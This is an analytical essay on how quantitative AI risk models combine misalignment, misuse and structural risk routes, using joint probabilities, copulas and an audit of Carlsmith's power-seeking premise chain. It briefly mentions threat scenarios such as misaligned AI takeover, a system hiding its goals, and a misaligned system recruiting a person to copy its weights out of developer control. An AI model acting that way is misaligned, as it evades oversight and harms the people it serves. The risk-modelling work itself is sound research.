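# How quantitative AI risk models represent dependence between misalignment, misuse and structural routes

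## The three routes and the models that put numbers on them

Quantitative models of AI risk estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually for one causal path, or route, at a time. In the misalignment route, AI systems pursue goals nobody intended. In the misuse route, people use AI systems to do harm. In the structural route, competition, dependence or institutional failure produces harm that nobody chose. Estimating the total risk or the effect of a safety measure means combining the separate estimates, which requires an assumption about how the routes depend on one another.

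Suppose a model gives 20% for misalignment and 10% for misuse, and a government then makes catastrophic misuse impossible. Leaving the structural route aside, the remaining risk may be 20%. But if the 10% counts the futures in which misuse causes a catastrophe first, some of those futures may also contain a misaligned system that would have caused one a few years later. The remaining risk could then be anywhere from 20% to 30%. Even if 20% is correct, the two numbers don't determine how much the government reduced the risk, because the total beforehand could also have been anywhere from 20% to 30%.

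### Where the routes come from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that analysts tended to sort AI risks into misuse, where people act unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They objected that both labels describe only the last step before the harm. They pointed to one reading of the First World War, in which rigid railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization. Nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as designed, yet the technology may have helped start the war. For such cases they proposed a structural perspective, which assumes that changing one agent's behavior would often barely change the risk.

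The accident category has since split. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. They use "mistake" for harm that the system does not foresee, such as burning out a transmission line that it did not know needed maintenance. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and set mistakes aside. A model with the three routes used here also largely leaves out mistakes, so its total is slightly incomplete.

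*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists other schemes for classifying AI risks, with two, three and four categories. One of them groups accidents with malicious misuse and puts misaligned goals in a separate category. Definitions of catastrophe also differ. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A misalignment estimate that uses one of these definitions cannot be added to a misuse estimate that uses the other.

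The structural route is the hardest to define. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, since misuse and accidents have structural causes too. A modeler can still define a structural route, as the post acknowledges, but its boundaries will be vague. This can lead to double counting, because competition between developers can enter a model both as its own route and as a common driver, a variable that raises the probability of several routes at once.

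### A story in which the routes mix

A developer might plan to hold back a new model for six months so that one team can build filters that stop users from getting help with weapons and another can test whether the model conceals its goals. If a rival then releases a comparable system and the developer responds by shipping three months early, with both jobs half finished, the early release raises the chance of catastrophe through both the misuse and misalignment routes.

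Something similar happened on a small scale in 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. The chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit at the time.

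AI developers have acknowledged the same pressure in writing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise. This approach covers more than one route, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of it to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as well as to loss of control. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Its main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases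 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." These documents are good evidence that the link exists, but they don't indicate how large it is.

### Joint and conditional probability

A hundred imagined futures, all equally likely, can illustrate the arithmetic. In 20 of them misalignment would lead to catastrophe if nothing else caused one first, and in 10 of them misuse would. The joint probability is the share of the hundred futures in which both would. The conditional probability of misalignment given misuse is the share of the 10 misuse futures in which misalignment would also lead to catastrophe.

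If the routes are independent, misalignment is equally likely with or without misuse, so 20% of the 10 misuse futures, or 2, are also misalignment futures. If the routes are mutually exclusive, no future contains both. At the opposite extreme, the misuse route is nested inside the misalignment route, so every misuse future is also a misalignment future.

| How the routes overlap | Futures with both | Misalignment given misuse | Catastrophes in total | Left after blocking misuse | Averted |
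|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Independent | 2 | 20% | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| Nested | 10 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A common driver increases the overlap. Suppose developers race in 50 of the hundred futures. With a race, misalignment would lead to catastrophe 30% of the time and misuse 16%; without one, the figures are 10% and 4%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. Even if the routes are independent once we know whether there is a race, the expected overlap rises from 2 futures to 2.6, and the total falls from 28% to 27.4%. The total changes little even though a race triples one probability and quadruples the other. The value of acting on the driver changes much more, because preventing the race lowers the total to 13.6%, while blocking misuse lowers it only to 20%.

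Another argument suggests that misalignment and misuse overlap less. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. A would-be dictator can use such a system only if it does roughly what its operator wants, so a coup that relies on a misaligned system fails. An aligned system has no goals of its own for which to seize power. Each future therefore seems able to contain only one of the two catastrophes.

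I don't think this argument justifies setting the joint probability to zero, and the two philosophers themselves settle on a tradeoff that varies with context. The exclusion is most convincing for a single system at a single moment. Over decades there will be many systems, and a world that escapes misuse of an aligned one may later build a misaligned one. Both routes can also contribute to the same event. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights (the model's learned parameters) out of the developer's control. The argument also doesn't cover misuse of less capable systems, which need not be able to take over anything.

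Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks that they call "independent": takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI, preventive war, an accumulation of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI. They mean that the five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. In a footnote they allow that the risks may be anti-correlated, because learning that misaligned takeover is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more probable. Their main argument is that racing makes catastrophe more likely across the list, which makes racing a common driver of the risks. A modeler who treated the risks as statistically independent and multiplied their probabilities would miss both the possible anti-correlation and the common driver.

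Blocking a route also differs from learning that it is closed. Blocking a route means intervening to reduce its probability to zero. The table assumes that this does not change the other route's probability, but it may. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. If so, the added risk from misuse offsets part of the reduction in risk from misalignment.

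### Route probability and cause share

Each figure in the table is a route probability, the chance that a route would lead to a catastrophe if no other route caused one first. A cause share is the chance that a given route is the one that causes the catastrophe. Cause shares add up to the total risk because each catastrophe is counted under only one route, while route probabilities add up to more than the total whenever the routes overlap.

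Treating a route's cause share as the amount of risk that blocking it would remove can badly mislead. For example, the route probabilities could stay at 20% for misalignment and 10% for misuse, with an overlap of 8 futures in 100, for a total risk of 22%. If misuse always happens first because it needs less advanced systems, its cause share is 10% and misalignment's is 12%, so misuse appears to account for nearly half the risk. But blocking misuse would still leave a risk of 20%, because misalignment would have caused harm anyway in 8 of the 10 misuse futures.

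If the opening figures of 20% and 10% are cause shares, the total risk is 30%. Blocking misuse leaves the 20% from misalignment, plus the part of the 10% in which misalignment would have caused a bad outcome later. If the routes are independent and equally likely to strike first when both would occur, the remaining risk is about 21%. With strong positive dependence it could approach 30%, and blocking misuse would do little more than delay the bad outcome. Both kinds of figure need a stated time horizon, which determines whether a later failure counts.

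Another weakness of cause shares is that someone has to assign the cause. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch describes companies that hand their management to software to keep up with competitors. The automated firms begin trading mostly with one another, regulators lose track of them, and they eventually use up resources that people need to survive. The ending is the same in a second version, where engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Critch offers two explanations, which he considers compatible: many agents each played a significant part, or competitive pressure gradually shut humans out. But the companies also pursue objectives at odds with human survival, so two analysts who agree on every event could classify the story differently, one as misalignment and the other as structural.

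### What goes into the models and what comes out

A premise chain is a list of claims that must all be true for a catastrophe to happen. Each claim is given a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, and the output is the product of these probabilities. For example, an 80% chance that someone builds sufficiently capable systems, a 50% chance that these are misaligned and a 50% chance that they then take control multiply to 20%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has this form. Jackson and colleagues describe a related method for cyberattacks and similar threats, in which analysts combine the frequency of initiating events, the chance that each attack is completed and the size of the harm to get a range for expected annual damage. A chain for one route does not include any information about the other routes.

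To build a Bayesian network, the modeler draws a graph whose arrows show direct dependence and gives each variable a table of conditional probabilities. The modeler can then calculate the probability of any variable and update it given evidence about another. The racing example above is a small Bayesian network, with an arrow from the race to each route and five numbers in its tables. A variable's table doubles in size with each added yes-or-no cause, so a variable with ten such causes needs 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues also point out that standard networks cannot contain loops, so modeling a race that weakens safeguards, which in turn intensifies the race, requires an extension. The MTAIR project has drawn a large map of this general kind for AI risk.

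Expert elicitation puts precisely worded questions to people with relevant knowledge, usually with a facilitator, and produces probabilities, often with ranges. It can stand alone as a survey, but it also supplies many of the numbers in chains and networks. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgments without some data to calibrate on, and few people know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. A survey that asks about each route separately collects route probabilities at best, or cause shares if the wording is loose, and neither shows how much the routes overlap.

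Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, find that most current risk models assume independent parameters and that the assumption is rarely justified. They are writing mainly about steps within a scenario, where an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelers assume independence partly because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Three routes have only four overlaps, three between pairs and one among all three, but few models include even those. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that their pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent, but they leave the function that should combine them as a placeholder.

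### Substitutability

Economists ask how easily one input can replace another without changing output. We can similarly ask whether more protection on one route can make up for less on another without changing total risk. Protection on a route is one minus the route probability, so the example has 80% protection against misalignment and 90% against misuse.

With nested routes, overall safety equals the lower of the two levels, 80%, and even perfect protection against misuse would not raise it. This is the weakest-link case, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) is zero. With mutually exclusive routes, σ is infinite, and a gain of ten points against misuse exactly offsets a loss of ten against misalignment. Independent routes are partial substitutes. Overall safety starts at 72%, and offsetting a one-point loss against misalignment requires a gain of about 1.1 points against misuse, while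 offsetting a five-point loss requires a gain of six. A ten-point loss cannot be offset, because 70% protection against misalignment caps overall safety at 70% even with perfect protection against misuse.

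## Calculating substitutability from a joint probability

To calculate σ, a modeler writes the chance of no catastrophe as a function of the protection levels, then measures how fast the exchange rate between them worsens as one level falls and the other rises. Let q₁ be protection against misalignment, q₂ protection against misuse, and S the chance that neither route leads to catastrophe. If J is the joint probability, then

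S = q₁ + q₂ − 1 + J

Subtracting both route probabilities from 1 removes the overlapping futures twice, and adding J puts them back once. With the running example's route probabilities of 20% and 10%, S = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 + J = 0.7 + J.

The exchange rate, R, is the number of points of protection against misuse that make up for losing one point against misalignment while S stays the same. For small changes, R equals the effect of q₁ on S divided by the effect of q₂ on S (the ratio of the two partial derivatives). The elasticity compares R with the ratio of the protection levels along a curve of constant S:

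σ = (percentage change in q₂/q₁) ÷ (percentage change in R)

σ is large when the ratio can change a lot with little change in R, which means substitution stays easy. It is close to zero when even a small change in the ratio raises R sharply.

### Exclusive, independent and nested routes

Mutually exclusive routes have J = 0, so S = q₁ + q₂ − 1. A point of protection on either route adds one point to S, so R is always 1. Since R never changes, σ is infinite.

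If the routes are independent, J is the product of the two route probabilities, (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), and the formula for S simplifies to q₁q₂. A small increase in q₁ then raises S by q₂ times that increase, and a small increase in q₂ raises S by q₁ times that increase. The exchange rate R is therefore equal to the ratio q₂/q₁, so the two always change by the same percentage and σ = 1.

Nested routes overlap as much as possible, so J equals the smaller route probability and S = min(q₁, q₂). If q₁ is lower than q₂, no gain in q₂ can offset a loss in q₁, and R is infinite. If q₁ is higher, a small loss in q₁ needs no offset, and R is zero. R changes only where q₁ = q₂, so σ is 0.

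### The limits on the joint probability

The exclusive and nested cases are also the extremes that probability theory allows. S cannot exceed either protection level, because avoiding catastrophe requires both protections to hold. Nor can it fall below q₁ + q₂ − 1, because the futures in which at least one protection fails cannot outnumber the two sets of failures added together. A probability also cannot be negative, so

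max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 1) ≤ S ≤ min(q₁, q₂)

These limits are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them explicitly, though they were already implicit in George Boole's work. The lower limit is above zero only when the two routes' probabilities add up to more than 100%. Routes with probabilities of 70% and 60%, for example, must overlap in at least 30% of futures, so a model with these numbers cannot treat them as mutually exclusive.

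Assuming independence always gives a value of S between the bounds, but rarely one in the middle. In the running example, the bounds are 70% and 80%, and independence gives 72%. In general, the distance from the exclusive bound to the independence value, as a fraction of the distance from the exclusive bound to the nested bound, equals the larger route probability, which is 20% here. A modeler who assumes independence for lack of better information therefore chooses a value close to the one that makes blocking a route look most valuable.

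### A formula for the cases in between

To describe intermediate cases, suppose that every possible future has two scores between 0 and 1. One ranks futures by how hard they are to protect against misalignment, and the other ranks them by how hard they are to protect against misuse. A protection level of 0.8 against either risk holds in the 80% of futures where the score for that risk is at most 0.8, and fails in the rest. S is the share of futures in which neither score exceeds its protection level. A copula is the function that gives this share for every pair of protection levels. It describes only the dependence between the scores, not how good the protection is.

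Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, include copulas among the techniques that AI risk modelers could borrow from other fields. The Clayton copula is convenient here because it has a single parameter, θ:

S = (q₁^−θ + q₂^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ)

At θ = −1, this reduces to the formula for mutually exclusive routes, which is the lower Fréchet bound (with S set to zero if it would be negative). As θ approaches 0, S approaches the product q₁q₂, the value under independence. As θ grows without limit, S approaches the lower of q₁ and q₂, which is the upper Fréchet bound.

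Differentiating it gives σ directly. The effect of q₁ on S is S^(1+θ) × q₁^−(1+θ), and the effect of q₂ has the same form. The factor containing S cancels when one is divided by the other, which leaves

R = (q₂/q₁)^(1+θ)

If the ratio of the protection levels rises by 1%, R rises by about (1 + θ)%, so σ = 1/(1 + θ) at every pair of protection levels.

Kendall's tau, a standard measure of dependence, expresses the same thing on a scale from −1 to 1. Pick two futures at random. Tau is the chance that the one with the higher misalignment score also has the higher misuse score, minus the chance that it has the lower one. For the Clayton copula tau is θ/(θ + 2), and replacing θ with 1/σ − 1 gives

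tau = (1 − σ)/(1 + σ)

An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of one third. Negative dependence gives an elasticity above 1.

### The same curves in economics

Economists usually describe substitution with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, each raised to the power r, and raises that sum to the power 1/r. Its elasticity is 1/(1 − r), and r corresponds to −θ. *Finite-Horizon Reversible Investment under Multi-Factor Dynamics* (2026) lists the function's limits. As r approaches 0, it becomes Cobb–Douglas, a product of powers. As r falls toward minus infinity, it becomes Leontief, in which the scarcest input determines the output. As r approaches 1, the inputs become perfect substitutes. These limits correspond to independent, nested and mutually exclusive routes, respectively.

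With equal weights, the CES function and the Clayton copula have the same curves of constant output and therefore the same σ, but only the copula gives a probability. With protection levels of 0.8 against misalignment and 0.9 against misuse, the CES function with r = −1 and weights of one half gives 0.85. This can't be the chance of avoiding both catastrophes, because it is higher than the chance of avoiding misalignment alone. The Clayton copula with θ = 1 gives 0.735. The results differ because the copula's formula subtracts 1 inside the brackets, which ensures that S equals q₁ when misuse is blocked. A CES index can still rank safety policies by their protection levels, but anyone who reads it as a survival probability will overestimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

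Within the Archimedean family of copulas, a modeler who wants one constant σ has to use the Clayton copula, with independence as its σ = 1 case. Archimedean copulas, a large family, transform each input separately, add the results and transform the sum. *Geometry of quasi-sum production functions with constant elasticity of substitution property* (2013) proves that a function with this structure has constant σ only if it is of the CES type, of the Cobb–Douglas type or, with two inputs, a function of their ratio alone. A ratio cannot serve as a survival probability, since raising one protection level would reduce it. In the other two cases, S must equal the remaining protection level when the other route is blocked, which forces equal weights and fixes the rest of the formula.

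In economics, Growiec's *A new class of production functions* (accepted in 2007) uses a copula to derive the CES function. It treats each new production idea as a random pair of productivities, one for labor and one for capital. Each productivity follows a Pareto distribution, in which very high values are rare but not negligible, and a Clayton copula links the two. The technology frontier consists of all pairs that a new idea has the same probability of exceeding in both productivities, and a firm chooses its best point on that frontier. Total output then follows a Cobb–Douglas function if the two productivities are independent, and a CES function if they are dependent and their Pareto distributions have equal exponents.

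Growiec's model is a precedent for calculating substitutability from a joint distribution, though its elasticity also depends on how the firm combines labor and capital, so it isn't simply 1/(1 + θ). The paper gives no basis for choosing θ. Growiec acknowledged having no empirical evidence on the pattern of dependence, and picked the Clayton family to illustrate the possible effects of dependence. AI risk modelers, too, lack empirical evidence on how the routes depend on each other.

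### The example of 20% and 10%

The table applies these formulas to the running example. All the probabilities and savings are in percentage points.

| Case | θ | σ | Tau | Both routes | Total risk | Saved by blocking misuse | Saved by blocking misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | −1 | infinite | −1 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 8 | 18 |
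| Clayton, partial overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Nested | infinite | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, blocking both routes removes all of the total risk. Unless the routes are mutually exclusive, this is more than the sum of the reductions from blocking each route alone. In the independent row, the separate reductions are 8 and 18 points, or 26 in total, while blocking both routes removes 28.

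The total risk always exceeds the sum of the reductions from blocking each route alone by J, the probability that both routes lead to catastrophe. Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe through misalignment and p₂ the probability through misuse, so that the total risk is p₁ + p₂ − J. Blocking misuse alone leaves a risk of p₁, a reduction of p₂ − J. Blocking misalignment alone leaves a risk of p₂, a reduction of p₁ − J. These reductions add up to p₁ + p₂ − 2J, which is J less than the total risk, because only blocking both routes prevents catastrophe in futures where both lead to it. The proof assumes only that blocking one route leaves the other's probability unchanged, so it doesn't require a copula.

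The risk reduction credited to blocking a route therefore depends on which route is blocked first. In the Clayton row, blocking misuse reduces risk by 6.5 points if misuse is blocked first, but by the full 10 if misalignment is already blocked. If two teams each block one route and report their reduction as if the other team had done nothing, their figures will add up to 3.5 points less than the reduction they achieve together.

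A modeler with an estimate of J can also calculate σ from it. In the earlier racing example, where the overlap is 2.6 points, the Clayton formula gives a σ of about 0.73. An overlap of 8 points would give about 0.11. When both risks are small, σ is approximately p₁p₂/J. For example, if learning that misuse would lead to catastrophe doubles the probability that misalignment would too, σ is about one half. This approximation is rough for risks of 20% and 10%, where σ = 0.5 implies an overlap of 4 points instead of the Clayton formula's 3.5.

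### What one joint probability leaves open

Calculating the effect of blocking a route completely doesn't require the elasticity σ, because the joint probability J already determines how much the risk falls. The elasticity matters for partial improvements, where the calculation needs the stronger assumption that the copula stays the same when someone intervenes. This means the policy must raise a protection level without changing how the two scores depend on each other.

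Suppose a policy cuts the misuse probability in the Clayton row from 10% to 5%. If the copula stays fixed, total risk falls by 3.3 points. If the policy works mainly where governance is already good and misalignment is unlikely, total risk could fall by as much as 5 points, because the policy would stop misuse in futures where misalignment would not have caused a catastrophe. If it works mainly in badly governed futures, total risk might fall by only 1.5 points, because misalignment would still lead to catastrophe in many of the futures where the policy stopped misuse. All three cases begin with the same joint probability and end with the same two protection levels.

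There are good reasons to doubt that copulas stay fixed in this field. A safety rule that only careful developers obey changes which futures remain dangerous. An end to racing removes a common cause of both routes, so it changes their dependence as well as their probabilities. Assuming a fixed copula seems most reasonable for a technical safeguard that works about equally well whatever developers and governments do.

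The choice of copula family is a separate assumption that can matter just as much. The Clayton formula above makes dependence strongest among the safest futures and weak among the most dangerous ones, so a future that puts very little strain on one protection tends to put little on the other. A modeler who thinks that rare, extreme conditions such as an all-out race would overwhelm both protections needs the reverse pattern. They can get it by flipping the copula, which means applying the formula to the route probabilities instead of the protection levels.

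With θ = 1, the flipped version has the same tau, one third, but the overlap rises from 3.5 points to 7.1, and the reduction in risk from blocking misuse falls from 6.5 points to 2.9. The elasticity is no longer constant, and at the example's protection levels it is about 0.17 instead of 0.5. Even a good estimate of tau is therefore not enough to determine how much a policy would reduce risk.

### Small risks

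When both route probabilities are small, assuming that the routes are independent gives nearly the same total risk as assuming that they are mutually exclusive. If the probabilities are 2% and 1%, the total is 3% for exclusive routes and 2.98% for independent ones, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of the inputs. Someone who believes the risks are this low and the routes are roughly independent can therefore add the two probabilities.

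Strong positive dependence still matters when the risks are low. If the routes are nested, the total is 2%, and blocking misuse reduces it by zero instead of about one percentage point. The choice of copula family also matters more than before. With θ = 1, blocking misuse reduces the total by 0.96 points under the ordinary Clayton copula and 0.33 under the flipped one. When risks are low, bad futures are rare, and the two versions differ most in how likely the rare bad futures on one route are to be bad on the other too.

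### Protection levels and budgets

An elasticity between protection levels describes how safety on one route makes up for danger on another. But governments and companies decide how to divide money and staff, and σ between budgets can be quite different from σ between protection levels because the first dollar spent on a route may buy more protection than the hundredth.

When routes are mutually exclusive, σ between protection levels is infinite, so the levels are perfect substitutes. Even then, dividing a budget between routes can be better than spending it all on one. Suppose misalignment has a probability of 20%, misuse has a probability of 10%, and each billion dollars spent on a route halves its probability. Spending three billion on misalignment cuts it to 2.5% and leaves misuse at 10%, for a total of 12.5%. Spending two billion on misalignment and one billion on misuse cuts each to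 5%, for a total of 10%.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a similar curve for the overall danger from new technology. In its illustrative model, society gives up some of its possible consumption to lower the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. The hazard rate is proportional to the share of possible consumption that society keeps, raised to a power greater than one. If that power is two, giving up the first tenth of consumption lowers the hazard rate by 19% of its starting value. Increasing the share given up from five tenths to six tenths lowers it by only 9% of its starting value.

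Their model has a single hazard rate, so it does not represent substitution between routes. Extending it to several routes would require a spending curve for each route and an estimate of the dependence between them. The curves and the dependence would each need their own evidence.

### Interaction on different scales

Two causes interact when their combined effect differs from the effect expected from each one separately. The expected effect depends on the scale of the calculation. If the modeler multiplies protection levels, independent routes show no interaction, because 0.8 × 0.9 gives the correct combined protection of 72%. If the modeler adds risks, the same routes appear to interact negatively, because 20% and 10% add up to 30% but the actual total risk is 28%.

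The sign of the interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% when developers neither race nor cut safety staff, 30% when they do only one of these things and 60% when they do both. On an additive scale, each change adds 20 percentage points, so both together should give 50%. The actual risk is higher, so the interaction is positive. On a multiplicative scale, each change triples the risk, so both together should give 90%. The actual risk is lower, so the interaction is negative. Logistic models add effects on the logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). They predict about 62% on that scale, so the interaction is slightly negative.

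The claim that race conditions and staff cuts "reinforce each other" therefore means little unless the writer specifies the scale. The additive scale is usually the relevant one when a decision depends on how many catastrophes a policy would avert.

In their October 2026 framework, Sienicki and Sienicki use a logistic equation of this kind to give each pathway a score between zero and one. The equation includes variables such as capability, access and weak safeguards, with extra terms for pairs of variables. They caution that a positive coefficient on a pair doesn't guarantee a positive interaction in the score. Suppose the score starts at 0.5, each of two variables adds 2 inside the logistic function, and their interaction adds another 0.5. The first variable raises the score from 0.5 to 0.88. The second raises it only to 0.99, despite the positive coefficient, because the score is already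 near its ceiling.

Sienicki and Sienicki have not calibrated their equation and say that its scores have no established relation to the probability of catastrophe, so the scores cannot go into the formulas for S either. The equation has a placeholder for a function that combines four scores, for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition. A copula could fill that placeholder only after someone had converted the scores into probabilities of the same event over the same period. Choosing a copula before then would make the result look more precise than its inputs.

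### Adding the structural route

Describing three routes requires seven numbers: the three route probabilities, the three pairwise overlaps and the overlap among all three. The pairwise overlaps don't determine the last of these. If each route has a probability of 10% and each pair overlaps in 2% of futures, all three could coincide in anywhere from 0% to 2% of futures, so total risk could be anywhere from 24% to 26%. As in the earlier result, blocking all three routes reduces total risk by more than the sum of the reductions from blocking each one alone. The difference is the probability that at least two routes would have led to catastrophe.

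The Clayton copula replaces all four overlaps with one parameter. *Intertemporal Cost-efficient Consumption* (2024) gives the version for any number of variables and chooses it precisely because one parameter makes it easy to use. For three routes it is

S = (q₁^−θ + q₂^−θ + q₃^−θ − 2)^(−1/θ)

With a structural route of 10% added to the running example and θ = 1, total risk is 32.1%, compared with 35.2% under independence. This simple approach gives every pair of routes the same σ, which is hard to defend for AI. Competition could make structural harm and misalignment likely in the same futures, which would put their σ below 1. A would-be dictator depends on an obedient system, which makes misuse and misalignment partly exclusive and would put their σ above 1.

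A single σ also has an upper limit when there are more than two routes. Two routes that each have a probability of 50% can be mutually exclusive, but together they then cover every possible outcome, so a third route must overlap with at least one of them. For three routes, the Clayton formula gives a valid copula only if θ is at least −0.5, which limits σ to 2.

Economists have met a similar difficulty with CES functions. They often handle it by nesting, which combines two inputs with one elasticity and then combines the result with a third input using another. A modeler could do the same with copulas, joining misalignment to the structural route first and then adding misuse. But misuse would then have the same dependence on both of the other routes, and a different order would give a different model. *Empirical estimates of the elasticity of substitution of a KLEM production function* (Malliet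 and Reynès, 2022) treats the nesting structure itself as a restriction and uses a more general function to avoid it. The paper concerns climate policy, where the results of economic models depend crucially on the elasticities.

For three routes, a modeler can state all seven probabilities, which is simpler than using a copula. This is enough if the only question is what happens when someone blocks one or more routes completely, and if blocking one route leaves the others unchanged.

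## Auditing a premise chain

A typical estimate supplies only one of these seven probabilities, often by multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) built such a chain for misalignment, and 12 reviewers and 21 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) have since worked through it. The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The premises must come true by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

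| Premise | What must be true | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
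| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities gives about 5%. Because they are conditional, the multiplication is valid however strongly the premises depend on one another. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about their own formula. The inputs are much less secure. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six original figures in place, so their product is at most about half his revised estimate.

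Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe can happen even if some of the six premises are false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A developer might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or a system too limited to count as APS might seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these cases. But if some of the six probabilities are too high, the true risk could be below 5%.

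A modeler who wants to use this figure alongside estimates for misuse and structural harm can audit it in four steps: find the routes that the final event excludes, mark the premises that other routes share, ask how the probability of each premise would change if someone blocked another route, and check how the total risk estimate incorporates the figure.

### Which routes the final event excludes

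Carlsmith's final event is a loss of power that people did not intend, caused by systems whose objectives went wrong. In a footnote he excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people, as well as misalignment that causes a catastrophe without power-seeking. The 5% estimate therefore leaves out the misuse route and much of the structural route, such as a gradual handover of power that people agree to at each stage. One reviewer, Ben Levinstein, wanted more attention to the possibility that humans give AI systems power voluntarily.

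The right figure to use also depends on the model's threshold for harm. The product after the high-impact failures premise is 13.5%, Carlsmith's implied chance that misaligned power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage by 2070. A model that counts any disaster of that size should use 13.5%. Combining the full chain's 5%, which is for existential catastrophe, with a misuse estimate for trillion-dollar disasters would mix two different outcomes.

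It is also unclear whether the 5% is a route probability or a cause share. If an engineered pandemic ended AI development in 2045, the timelines premise would be false, even if misaligned systems would otherwise have taken over in 2060. The chain, read literally, therefore gives something close to a cause share. Forecasters can avoid some of this ambiguity by changing the question. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe." This wording sets aside disasters before APS systems exist, but not a coup that uses an obedient APS system before a misaligned one takes over.

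### Premises that other routes share

No one can misuse an APS system until someone has built one, so the misuse route shares the timelines premise and most of the incentives premise with the misalignment route. Misuse of weaker systems doesn't depend on either premise. The alignment difficulty premise matters to both routes, but it can affect their risks in opposite directions, since obedient systems can be easier to misuse.

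Competition affects several premises in the chain, though it isn't a separate premise. Under alignment difficulty, Carlsmith mentions harmful competition when explaining why developers might knowingly deploy risky systems. Under high-impact failures, he expects less responsible actors to deploy first and others to follow or get left behind. When he discusses whether society could correct the problem, he notes that careful developers may face an "alignment tax," meaning they must spend more or accept less capable systems than their rivals. A modeler who adds a separate structural chain for competition should therefore expect it to overlap with this one.

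To see the effect of shared premises, suppose that misuse requires the same timelines and incentives premises as misalignment, which hold together with a probability of 52%, and that it then leads to existential catastrophe 10% of the time (an invented figure). Misuse then has a route probability of 5.2%. The probabilities of Carlsmith's other four premises multiply to 9.9%, which gives misalignment a route probability of 5.1%. If nothing else connects the routes, both would lead to catastrophe in 52% × 9.9% × 10%, or about 0.51%, of futures. Multiplying the two route probabilities as if they were independent gives only 0.27%.

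The shared premises nearly double the overlap because both routes can occur only in the same 52% of futures. In general, when two chains share some premises and are otherwise independent, the overlap equals the product of the two route probabilities divided by the probability of the shared premises. For small risks, σ is then approximately the probability of the shared premises, which is about 0.5 here.

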